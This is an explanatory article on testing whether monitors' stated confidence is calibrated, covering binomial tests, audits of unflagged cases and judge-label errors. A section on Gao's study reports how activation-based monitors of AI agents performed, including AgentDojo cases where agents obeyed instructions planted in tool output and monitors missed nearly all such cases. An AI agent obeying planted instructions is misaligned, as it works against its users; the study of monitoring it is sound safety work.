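# Testing whether a monitor's stated confidence matches how often it is right

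## What a monitor claims when it reports 90% confidence

A monitor is a program, model or person that watches a stream of activity and reports whether a specified event is occurring or has occurred. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces the statistical study of monitors to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, beginning with Shewhart's rule, which raised an alarm as soon as a measurement fell outside preset limits. Monitors now include earthquake sensors, power-grid detectors and language models that check other models' answers for false claims. Many attach a number to each report, called their stated confidence. A monitor is calibrated if this number matches how often its reports are correct, so that about 90% of the reports it makes at 90% confidence are correct. The idea comes from the forecasting literature. *Calibration through the Lens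 of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains it as a way to interpret a predicted probability when we can observe only outcomes.

A program that monitors fill weights on a bottling line displays "90% confident that the process has changed". Engineers then open the machine and find either a worn valve or nothing wrong. Neither finding shows whether 90% was the right number, and testing that requires knowing what the number refers to. Software uses this wording for at least five different quantities, which can differ widely on the same data.

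### Five readings of the same number

A report of 90% confidence most naturally means that, given all the measurements so far, the probability that the process has already changed is 0.90. Statisticians call this a posterior probability. Computing it requires a model of how the measurements behave before and after a change, and a prior assumption about how often changes begin. Halme and Koivunen give the standard recursion, which Shiryaev developed in the 1960s. Before each new measurement, the program raises its previous probability p to p + (1 − p)ρ, to allow for the chance ρ that the change starts at this step. It then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new measurement is after a change than before one. With p = 0.50, ρ = 0.01 and a measurement nine times more probable after a change, the new probability is about 0.90. If the assumed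 ρ is ten times too high, the result will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

A monitor can also report 90% confidence in a verdict of "no change". Many monitors choose between two labels and report the probability of whichever label they chose. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests five such models as detectors of false or inconsistent statements in language model output. It defines confidence as c = max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability that the error is present. At p = 0.10, the label is "absent" and c is 0.90, so a log that keeps c without the label doesn't show whether the monitor judged the error present or absent.

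Vendors also rescale the probabilities they display. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) documents three formulas in two products: the top label's probability itself, a stretched version that runs from 0 at pure guessing to 1 at certainty, and a version based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options. With two options and a top probability of 0.90, these formulas give 0.90, 0.80 and 0.53. Anyone who compares the displayed number with observed frequencies without first undoing the rescaling will find a gap that comes from the display alone.

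A technician who responds to every alarm cares instead about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision describes the alarm rule's whole record, in which individual alarms may rest on strong or weak evidence. Halme and Koivunen show that if the program sounds its alarm when the posterior probability reaches b, the probability that the alarm comes before the change is at most 1 − b. An alarm threshold of 0.90 therefore gives a precision of at least 90%, provided that the model and the prior are right.

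Sometimes a monitor attaches the 90% to a time range, as in "the process changed between 14:05 and 14:25, with 90% confidence". The 90% is then the range's claimed coverage, the share of repeated trials in which the range contains the true changepoint, which is the time the process went from normal to abnormal. A range computed at the moment of the alarm can contain only times up to the alarm, so it misses the changepoint whenever the alarm is false, because the change then comes later or never. Some detectors are certain to raise a false alarm eventually on an unchanged process, and people often choose them for their shorter delays. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that with these detectors no such range can reach 90% coverage over all alarms for every possible changepoint. Saha and Ramdas therefore guarantee coverage only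 among alarms that come after the change.

Some stricter detectors keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm on an unchanged process below some ζ. For these, *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives an overall coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − ζ), where 1 − α is the coverage after a correct alarm. With ζ = 5%, a 90% range has an overall coverage of at least 85.5%. In either case, the range assumes that a change occurred, so its 90% is not evidence that one did.

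A hypothesis test with a 10% false-alarm rate raises an alarm on 10% of the trials in which nothing happened. Some software reports 1 minus this kind of rate as "confidence", which is easy to mistake for the probability that a change occurred. ChangePointTaylor, a package for the statistical language R, calculates confidence in a similar way. It sums the deviations of a series from its mean, measures the range of the running sum, and does the same for many resampled copies of the data in random time order. The confidence level is the share of copies with a smaller range than the real series. A level of 0.90 therefore means that about one in ten series with no change would have a range at least as large. The calculation does not include how often processes of this type change. CRAN's manual, *Package 'ChangePointTaylor'*, gives 0.9 as the default minimum for this level and 0.95 as the default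 for a separate confidence interval, so a user sees two different kinds of confidence in one analysis. BioPharm International's *Use of Change-Point Analysis for Process Monitoring and Control* (2009) misinterprets the confidence level as a posterior probability when it says that the level "indicates the likelihood of the change".

A table of counts shows how much this matters. Suppose the engineers run the bottling monitor on 1,000 shifts and later determine whether the process changed during each one. It changed in 20, and the monitor caught 18 of those changes. The monitor's false-alarm rate is 5%.

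| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process changed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Process unchanged | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The false-alarm rate comes from the row of unchanged shifts, where the test raised an alarm on 49 of 980 (5%). Precision comes from the alarm column, where 18 of 67 alarms were right (27%). Precision is this low because unchanged shifts outnumber changed ones by 49 to 1. If half the shifts had contained a change, about 95% of the alarms would have been right. Brom makes the same distinction for automatic decisions, where a limit on the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones limits a false discovery rate, not the error rate of a test.

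The table also shows that a monitor's stated confidence can match its overall accuracy and still be misleading about its alarms. Counting alarms and non-alarms together, the monitor gave the right verdict on 949 of 1,000 shifts. If it had reported 95% confidence in every verdict, that figure would have matched its overall record almost exactly, but the technician would still have found nothing wrong on 49 of 67 visits.

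### The definition of calibration

Write C for the confidence that a monitor attaches to a report. The monitor is calibrated if

P(correct | C = c) = c for every c that it uses.

A monitor's stated confidence matches its accuracy if, among all the reports it makes at confidence c, a fraction c are correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) use this condition in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and Brom uses it too. When the monitor reports the probability p of the event rather than confidence in a label, the condition becomes P(event | p) = p. For a time range, one instead counts how often the range contains the changepoint, and for a test's false-alarm rate, how often the monitor raises an alarm on trials without the event.

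The match must hold for every c because errors at different values of c can cancel out in an average. If a monitor states 90% on half of its reports and 70% on the other half, and is right on 80% of each, its average confidence equals its average accuracy even though both stated values are wrong. Errors can also cancel out within a single value of c. Suppose a monitor gives p = 0.9 on 100 cases and p = 0.1 on another 100, and the event is present in 80 of the cases at 0.9 and none of those at 0.1. Its labels are right in 180 of 200 cases, matching its stated 90%, but its alarms are right only 80% of the time and its non-alarms 100%. Checking p would reveal this error, which a check of c alone would miss.

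The definition concerns a fraction of reports, which makes calibration, in Brom's words, "a property of groups of predictions". A single case therefore cannot confirm or refute a 90% statement, since even a perfectly calibrated monitor is wrong one time in ten at this level. The worn valve does not show that the number was right, because a monitor whose true rate at "90%" is 60% would also have been right more often than not. A single outcome can refute a stated confidence only at the extremes, as when one wrong report refutes a claim of 100%.

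Overconfidence can be seen across a group of decisions, but not from a single mistake. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, gpt-6-luna stated a confidence of 0.9 or more on 65% of its decisions, averaged over five types of error, and was right on 77% of those.

Forecasters also have a reason to accept this test. *On Individual Risk* (2014) cites a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that a forecaster's own probability distribution assigns probability 1 to the forecasts being calibrated in the long run. Forecasters who believe their own numbers must therefore expect to pass, so a failure discredits the numbers by the forecasters' own standard. Passing is much weaker evidence in the numbers' favor. The paper calls calibration a minimal "sanity check", and its example shows that passing takes little skill.

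### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

In that example it rains on alternate days. One forecaster ignores the weather and announces 50% every day. Another has a crystal ball, announces 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated. On the bottling line, a monitor that printed "2% chance of a change" on every shift would also be calibrated, since 20 shifts in 1,000 did change, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which machine to open. Lin and colleagues state that, in general, a predictor that always repeats the base rate, the share of trials in which the event is present, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cases differ from the rest.

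The base-rate monitor lacks discrimination, the ability to separate cases with the event from cases without it by their scores. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A monitor that always states the same number produces only ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. An AUROC of 1 means every case with the event scores above every case without it.

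For decades, statisticians have distinguished calibration from refinement, which is how closely forecasts concentrate near 0 and 1. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) credits DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid with the argument that a forecaster needs both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. As *Calibeating* (2022) notes, it splits exactly into a calibration part and a refinement part. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who says 100% for each rainy day and 0% for each dry day scores 0. Both have a calibration part of zero, so the whole difference is refinement.

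Real forecasts also show, in milder form, that good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares predictions of home wins in Italian football. A forecast that only repeated the base rate was almost perfectly calibrated but barely distinguished likely home wins from unlikely ones. A statistical model was well calibrated, while the betting market was slightly under-confident. The market was still the better forecaster because its probabilities separated the matches more sharply.

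A monitor could instead state a 90% probability of change on every shift in which the process changed and 80% on every shift in which it did not. Its AUROC would be 1, and an alarm threshold of 85% would never produce an error. Yet it would report an 80% chance of a change on the 980 shifts that had none. AUROC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so even squaring every probability would leave it unchanged. Detection delay, the time from the start of the event to the alarm, has much the same limitation. In a medical setting, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a model that ranks patients correctly but consistently overestimates their risk. It also cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a report of discrimination and only 36% with one of calibration,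 so a reader who sees a good AUROC will often have no calibration result to go with it.

Always reporting the base rate is the more serious of the two defects, because relabelling can't make identical reports distinguish one shift from another. Anyone with enough past outcomes can repair the monitor that reports 90% and 80% by replacing those numbers with 100% and 0%.

The AUROC above measures how well p separates cases with the event from cases without it. Researchers also compute an AUROC for c, which measures how often confidence is higher on a correct verdict than on a wrong one. Liu and colleagues report averages of 0.67 to 0.73 for this second AUROC, so high confidence was a moderate sign of a correct verdict in their tests.

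### When an alarm is worth acting on

A calibrated probability is useful because someone can multiply it by a cost. Let A be the cost of acting on an alarm, whether or not the event is present, and let L be the loss from ignoring a real event, a loss that acting would avert in full. If the event is present with probability p, ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × L exceeds A, that is, when

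p > A / L.

Suppose that stopping the bottling line for inspection costs €4,000 and that running on after a real change costs €10,000. The threshold for stopping is then a 0.40 probability of a real change. A manager who reads the 5% false-alarm rate as "95% likely to be right" expects to lose €9,500 by ignoring an alarm, and so stops the line every time. The counts in the table put the probability at 27%, so the expected loss from ignoring an alarm is about €2,700, which is less than the cost of stopping. Over the 67 alarms, stopping every time costs €268,000, while ignoring all of them costs €180,000. If a missed change cost €100,000, the threshold would drop to 0.04 and the manager should stop at every alarm, even though most alarms would be false.

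Brom proves the matching rule for a monitor that acts on its own verdicts and passes doubtful ones to a person. If a review costs C_r and a wrong automatic action costs a larger sum C_e, the cheapest policy based on a calibrated confidence c is to accept verdicts with c above 1 − C_r/C_e and send the rest for review. For example, if a review costs €15 and an error costs €100, the threshold is 0.85. Every verdict stated at 0.9 or more is then accepted without review, at an expected cost of at most €10 each if the stated confidence is calibrated. But gpt-6-luna was right on only 77% of such verdicts, so accepting them would cost an average of €23 each, more than the €15 for reviewing them.

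Understated confidence also does harm. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives the example of a clinic that schedules a follow-up whenever a model's predicted probability of relapse exceeds 0.7. Among patients with a prediction of 0.7, the true average might be 0.5 or 0.9. If it is 0.5, the clinic gives appointments to patients whose risk is below its intended cut-off, and if it is 0.9, patients with predictions just under 0.7 miss follow-ups that the clinic intended them to have.

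The formula also shows why calibration alone is of little use. A monitor that always states 2% puts every shift on the same side of any threshold, so the manager makes the same choice each day and could have made it without the monitor. Brom advises against tuning the probability itself to minimise costs, because that distorts the number the threshold formula needs. A cautious manager should adjust the estimates of A and L instead of making the monitor exaggerate.

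## Setting up repeated trials

A test of stated confidence needs many trials, each an independent occasion on which the monitor makes a report that someone can later mark right or wrong. Each shift on the bottling line could be a trial, with an engineer opening the machine at the end. The result would still depend on what "changed" means, how far apart an alarm and a change may be, whether a trial is a shift or a single reading, which of the numbers displayed during the shift goes into the record, and how the engineer decides. Researchers have scored hospital monitors for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in several ways, and their work shows how much these choices matter.

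### Five choices to make first

The event needs a definition that two people would apply the same way. "The process has changed" could mean that the average fill weight has moved by more than 2 grams, or that an engineer has found a worn part, and some shifts will meet one condition but not the other. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports one model's precision as 11.4% under the Sepsis-3 definition, 6.8% under SEP-1 and 5.9% under ASE. The best definition matches both the monitor's wording and the decision that follows an alarm. If an alarm sends someone to look for a worn part, a drift in weight without a worn part should count as a false alarm.

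The time window is the longest gap allowed between an alarm and an event for the alarm to count as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 emergency-department visits at two hospitals in 2023. The software raised an alert in 7,183 of them. Sepsis followed within six hours of 550 alerts, a precision of 7.6%. Extending the window to the whole hospital stay raised the number of correct alerts to 2,253 and precision to 31.4%. A short window excludes early warnings that staff could have used, but a long one counts more coincidences as correct. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of all visits, so even random alerts would have been right about 3.7% of the time over the whole stay. If the monitor's alarms specify a horizon, such as "within four hours", the window has to match it. Otherwise, it should cover the period in which an alarm is still useful.

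A window that begins at the alarm has no starting point when there is no alarm. The sepsis study counted the same 3,180 missed cases under both windows, so the share of sepsis cases detected rose from 14.7% to about 41% even though the monitor missed no fewer patients. Dividing time into fixed blocks avoids this problem because researchers can check every block for the event, whether or not there was an alarm.

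The choice of unit, meaning what counts as one trial, affects the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) scored a newer version of the same software in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. With one trial per stay, scored by the highest prediction before sepsis began, the AUROC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%. These figures describe how well the monitor sorts patients over a whole stay. With every prediction as a trial, the AUROC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, which describes what a nurse faces when reading a single prediction.

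False-alarm rates also depend on whether they are measured per row of a dataset or per task. Gao (2026) works this out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* for monitors of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. One task can fill many rows and give the monitor many chances to raise an alarm. If each chance has a 5% false-alarm rate and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%, in ten chances and 64.2% in twenty. If the chances are not independent, the rate over ten can be anywhere from 5%, when the false alarms all fall on the same tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one. The rate per row therefore does not determine the rate per task, however many rows are collected.

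The natural choice for a trial is one occasion on which someone has to respond to an alarm. If engineers open the machine at most once per shift, each shift is one trial. Counting ten readings from one shift as ten trials would overstate the evidence, because those readings tend to be right or wrong together.

A monitor that updates its confidence every minute produces hundreds of values per shift, so the test also needs a rule for which one to record. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes two common rules. Fixed-horizon evaluation takes the score a set number of hours before sepsis begins. It shows how early a signal appears, but staff never know exactly how far away sepsis is, and patients who never develop it have no starting time to count back from. Peak-score evaluation takes the highest score over time. It suits an alarm with a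 threshold, because the peak determines whether the alarm ever goes off.

The peak probability from each shift is a poor choice for checking stated confidence. On an unchanged shift, a run of light bottles might raise the stated probability to 60% for a few minutes before it falls back to 1%. A record of peaks would count this as a wrong report at 60%, even though the monitor's output was soon corrected. Recording the probability at a moment staff can identify at the time, such as the end of each hour, avoids this problem. If people act only on alarms, the probability at the time of the alarm is the relevant one, but it is also unusually high.

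The test needs a source for the true answer, such as an inspection, a later outcome or an expert's reading of the record. Whoever supplies the answer should not see the monitor's report, because an engineer who knows that the display read 90% may search harder for a fault. The procedure for finding the answer should be the same for trials with and without an alarm.

Researchers should fix all five choices before they see any results. The precision of the sepsis alerts above was 7.6% or 31.4% depending only on the window, and two options for each of the five choices would let researchers pick the best of 32 results. Gao's procedure makes such picking visible. It fixes the unit and the alarm rule in advance, sets the threshold on separate data, stores a digital fingerprint of the threshold, and uses the test data once. Failed runs stay in the record and are not replaced. Gao still had to correct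 the rule for scores exactly equal to the threshold afterwards, and disclosed the correction and that it changed no decision.

### Simulation, replay and live operation

In a simulation, a program generates artificial measurements and switches from normal to abnormal at a time the researcher chooses, so the changepoint is known. A computer can generate thousands of shifts, including kinds of change that occur in a factory once in ten years. Simulation is the best check on a monitor's arithmetic. If the artificial shifts follow exactly the model that the monitor assumes, its posterior probabilities should be calibrated, and clear miscalibration points to a programming error.

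The researcher can then violate one assumption at a time. Suppose, as before, that the monitor's assumed rate of change is ten times too high. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and as long as changes are rare, the correct odds are roughly 0.9 to 1, or 47%. But a simulation can't show which of these artificial factories resembles the real one.

Replay adds events at known times to real recordings. Physicists use it to test their alert systems for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from colliding stars and black holes. Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues (2023), in *Low-latency gravitational wave alert products and their performance*, added 50,000 simulated signals, about one a minute, to 40 days of detector recordings that contained real noise and glitches. They streamed the result through the alert system as if it were arriving live, and matched a detection to a signal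 if they were within one second of each other. The search programs recovered 4,514 of the signals.

Part of this test directly checked stated confidence. Each alert comes with a sky map showing regions that should contain the source with a stated probability. The researchers counted how often the true position fell inside the region at each probability level and found that the fast maps' regions were slightly too small for their stated probabilities.

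The replay was much less informative about the alerts' stated probability that a signal is real. That probability depends on the base rate, and the researchers had deliberately set the rate of signals far too high. They expected on the order of a thousand detections in 40 days of replay, compared with a hundred in the whole observing run that followed, so they warn that the stated probabilities may be unrepresentative. The added signals also distorted one search program's estimate of the background noise, which biased its false-alarm rates upwards.

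Over 90% of the recovered black-hole mergers received a probability above 0.9 of being black-hole mergers. This does not test calibration because the figure includes only real mergers and leaves out any false reports that also received a probability above 0.9.

Replay can also provide trials for events that nobody has yet observed. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that gives the probability that a merger contains an object lighter than the Sun. For two candidates, a later analysis put this probability at 1, assuming that the signals were real. No one has ever confirmed such a detection, so nobody can yet mark these reports right or wrong, and the researchers had to train and test the classifier on added signals. Such tests cover only the kinds of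 event that someone thought to add. They also leave out whatever happens before the recording. For example, the replay in *First demonstration of early warning gravitational wave alerts* (2021) omitted about five seconds of delay from data transfer and detector calibration.

Live operation has the real base rate, events and delays, but labels arrive late and cost money. If 2% of shifts contain a change, 1,000 shifts give only about 20 events. People also respond to alarms, and an engineer who tightens a loose valve may prevent the change that would have shown that the alarm was right. The results may also not carry over to another site. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the score threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across institutions.

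Some methods monitor a deployed model without true labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods fill in the missing labels using assumptions about the model's calibration, and that such assumptions are hard to validate. Using these methods to test calibration would be circular, because they already rely on assumptions about it.

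### Auditing the cases without an alarm

In live use, people often label only the cases that raised an alarm, since somebody investigates those anyway. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, engineers who opened the machine only after an alarm would learn that 18 of 67 alarms were right. They would never learn of the 2 changes the monitor missed, and their records would look the same if it had missed 200. They could calculate precision, but not the base rate, the AUROC or the share of changes detected. They also couldn't check low stated probabilities, because a report of "2%" rarely triggers an alarm.

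Most of the error can lie on this unseen side. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes audits of a language model's labels on LinkedIn records, which treat a blind reading of each record as the truth. After 650 checks, it estimates about 21 misses for every false positive. It also estimates that the misses caused 91% of the bias that wrong labels introduced into a later analysis, with a 90% interval from 57% to 99%.

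Auditing a random sample of the cases without an alarm fills this gap, and OpenAI reviews unflagged activity at random for the same reason. Each audited case must then represent the unaudited cases like it. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) gives the usual weight as the size of a group divided by the number of its members audited.

Suppose the bottling monitor runs for 10,000 shifts and raises an alarm in 600 of them. The engineers inspect the machine after every alarm and after a random 470 (one in twenty) of the other 9,400 shifts.

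| | Shifts | Inspected | Changes found | Weight | Estimated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 600 | 600 | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| No alarm | 9,400 | 470 | 3 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,070 | 163 | | 220 |

The estimated base rate is 2.2% (220 in 10,000), and the monitor caught 73% of the changes (160 of about 220). Without the weights, the 1,070 inspections would give a base rate of 15% and a catch rate of 98% (160 of 163).

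The estimate of 60 missed changes is rough because it is based on only three finds. Its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 175, so the share detected could be anywhere from 48% to 93%. The audit also provides a first check of the monitor's low probabilities. If the monitor stated an average probability of 0.2% on the shifts without an alarm, the 470 inspections should have found about one change. They found three, but three or more would turn up about 7% of the time even if 0.2% were right, so this audit is too small to show whether 0.2% is too low.

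Auditors can use their time better by sampling some groups more heavily, as long as they record each group's sampling rate. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) describes a pilot audit of passages from company filings. The researchers checked 120 of the 223 passages that a model had labelled positive, but only 59 of the 1,740 for which no model had voted positive. A passage in the first group was about 16 times as likely to be sampled, so a plain average over the sample would badly misrepresent the full set of passages. In a later stage, the researchers recorded the sampling rate and weight for each of 150 small groups.

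*Don't Match the Noise* (2026) also warns that very low sampling rates produce large weights and unstable estimates. If the engineers had inspected only 47 of the shifts without an alarm, each change they found would have added 200 to the estimate.

*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) compares auditing the kinds of case that the monitor got wrong before with auditing a uniform random sample. It uses artificial data in which the errors had moved somewhere new without any visible sign. With about 100 audits, estimates from the targeted sample had a larger average error (0.066 against 0.058), and their 95% intervals contained the true value less often (88.9% of the time against 93.9%). The researchers built this case to be hard, so the result doesn't show that targeting usually fails, but it does support choosing some cases uniformly at random in any audit meant to find unknown errors.

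### Wrong labels and labels from a judge

All these counts assume that the labels are correct. If inspections wrongly found a change in 1% of unchanged shifts, they would add four or five false misses to the three real ones among the 470 audited shifts. The weighted estimate would then rise from 60 missed changes to about 150, even though the monitor had made no more mistakes. When events are rare, the labels' error rate needs to be well below the rate the audit measures.

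Language models now often supply the labels, in the role of a judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a measured accuracy. Let θ be the true share of correct reports, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct report, and q₀ the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The share that the judge accepts is then, on average,

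(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

One of their examples has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With this judge, a monitor that is right on 90% of the reports it makes with 90% confidence would appear right on 84% of them and look overconfident. If its 60% reports were right 60% of the time, they would appear right 66% of the time and look underconfident. The judge's errors would cancel out only at 75%, so a perfectly calibrated monitor would fail the test at almost every level of confidence, entirely because of the judge.

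Solving the formula for θ removes the bias if q₀ and q₁ are known. Researchers can estimate them by having people label a sample that the judge has also labelled. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.6 here, so random error in the judge's count grows by two-thirds. Uncertainty in q₀ and q₁ adds further error. In one case with these error rates, Lee and colleagues need about 200 human labels to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited judge labels. As q₀ + q₁ approaches 1, the judge's verdicts depend less and less on the truth, and at 1 no correction can recover θ.

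It may therefore be better to have people label the monitor's reports directly. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, used with human labels, gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone, though a judge did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the test, and in a calibration test this has to hold at each confidence level. Cases where a monitor states 60% confidence are probably harder than those where it states 99%, and the judge may also make more errors on them, so using a single pair of error rates for all cases could leave some bias at both levels. It is safest to collect human labels at every confidence level that matters.

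Lee and colleagues expect a different kind of change from Zhang and colleagues, so they choose a different correction. Zhang and colleagues score a large batch with model-made labels, then add the average difference between scores from true and model-made labels on a small batch that has both. Lee and colleagues show that this type of correction becomes biased if the share of correct cases differs between the two batches. Zhang and colleagues avoid this bias by collecting new true labels in every period. If only one old set of human labels is available, Lee and colleagues' method is safer, provided the judge has not changed.

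### A study of alarm thresholds for AI agents

Gao's study shows how these choices affect monitors that read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. It tests alarm thresholds, not stated probabilities, so its results do not show whether any monitor's confidence is calibrated. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, one that uses activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. A trial was a whole request, task or case, depending on the setting, and the thresholds were meant to keep the false alarm rate per trial below 5% or 10%.

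Setting a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% takes a minimum number of trials without the event. The strictest threshold that m such trials can provide is their highest score. This threshold allows more than 5% false alarms only if all m scores fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which happens with probability 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the threshold meets the limit, 0.95^m must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 trials. A 10% limit requires 29 at the same confidence. The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as later use. Even then, the calculation does not estimate how many real events the monitor will catch.

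These are the results for the joint monitor:

| Setting | Event | Trial | AUROC | False alarms and detections, 5% limit | False alarms and detections, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | One input | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | One request | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | The agent obeys a planted instruction | One case, ten attempts | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
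| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent fails its task | One task template | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the first two settings, the joint monitor stayed within both limits and caught more events than the monitor based on visible information. At the 5% limit, it caught 64% of high-stakes inputs, while the other monitor caught 38%. It still fell short of the 80% detection rate Gao had required.

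On AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which a tool's output contains a malicious instruction, the agent made ten attempts at each case. At least one attempt was safe in 75 cases, at least one was unsafe in 38, and 31 cases had both. The monitor with the highest AUROC, 0.922, averaged the activations over the whole request. At its 5% threshold, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

That contrast arises partly because the 0.922 was measured per attempt and the zero per case. But Gao's main activation monitor, with an AUROC of 0.803 per case, detected only 2 of the 38 cases. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and labels the test "support-insufficient" because it had only 38. Zero out of 38 is also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

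The 10% threshold failed in a different way on the same cases. The main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the joint monitor on 15 (20%). If the cases used to set the threshold and those used to test it had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao concludes that the two sets differed. Adding more cases like those used to set the threshold would not have fixed this.

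ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents on business software, had only 23 independent event-free trials for setting thresholds. Even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 29, so the monitors raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of 0% would have looked like a success.

Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results with fewer attempts per case and new thresholds. At the 5% limit, the monitor based on visible information detected 2 of 38 cases when each had ten attempts, but 5 of 14 when each had one. An organization that runs each task once would need the single-attempt test, with many more than 14 cases.

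## Testing a single confidence level

Suppose the bottling monitor has reported a change at 90% confidence on 100 shifts. Engineers opened the machine each time and found that 84 of the reports were right. A calibrated monitor would average 90 but score exactly 90 only 13% of the time. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) shows that a test requiring an exact match would usually fail a calibrated expert, who gets exactly 9 out of 10 questions right only 39% of the time. An exact match becomes even less likely as the number of questions grows. A useful test instead has to show whether 84 is further from 90 than chance would usually put it.

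### The exact binomial test

If each report is right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct reports K among n follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n reports are right. The test sets p to the claimed 0.90 and adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The probability of 84 or fewer correct reports is 4.0%. Since a monitor can also be right more often than it claims, the two-sided test doubles this to give a p-value of 8.0%. By convention, testers reject the claim when the p-value is below 5%, so 84 correct reports are compatible with the claimed 90%.

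A count of 83 has a p-value of 4.1% and is not compatible with calibration. At the high end, 95 is compatible (11.5%) and 96 is not (4.7%). The compatible counts therefore run from 84 to 95, and a calibrated monitor's count falls outside this range 4.4% of the time. The p-value is how often a calibrated monitor would do at least this badly, not the probability that the monitor is calibrated.

| Reports at 90% | Correct reports compatible with 90% | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 80% | Chance of rejection if the true rate is 85% |
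|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 to 20 | 20% | 7% |
| 50 | 41 to 49 | 56% | 21% |
| 100 | 84 to 95 | 81% | 33% |
| 400 | 348 to 371 | over 99% | 85% |

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) proposes a one-sided test that rejects only overconfidence. This test puts the whole 5% in the lower tail, so a monitor with 84 correct reports out of 100 fails it but passes the two-sided test. Testers therefore have to choose which test to use before they see the results. The one-sided test also does not detect understated confidence, which was harmful in the earlier clinic example.

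### An interval for the true rate

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value of the true rate p that the two-sided exact test would not reject. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) gives its limits in terms of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). For 84 correct reports out of 100, the interval runs from 75.3% to 90.6%, so the test would reject neither the claimed 90% nor a claim of 76%.

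Many people use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, k/n ± 1.96 × √(k/n × (1 − k/n) / n). It works poorly when the sample is small and the observed rate is near 100%, as is usually the case in tests of high confidence. If all 20 reports are right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives 83.2% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many datasets with known true rates. With 100 trials per dataset, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

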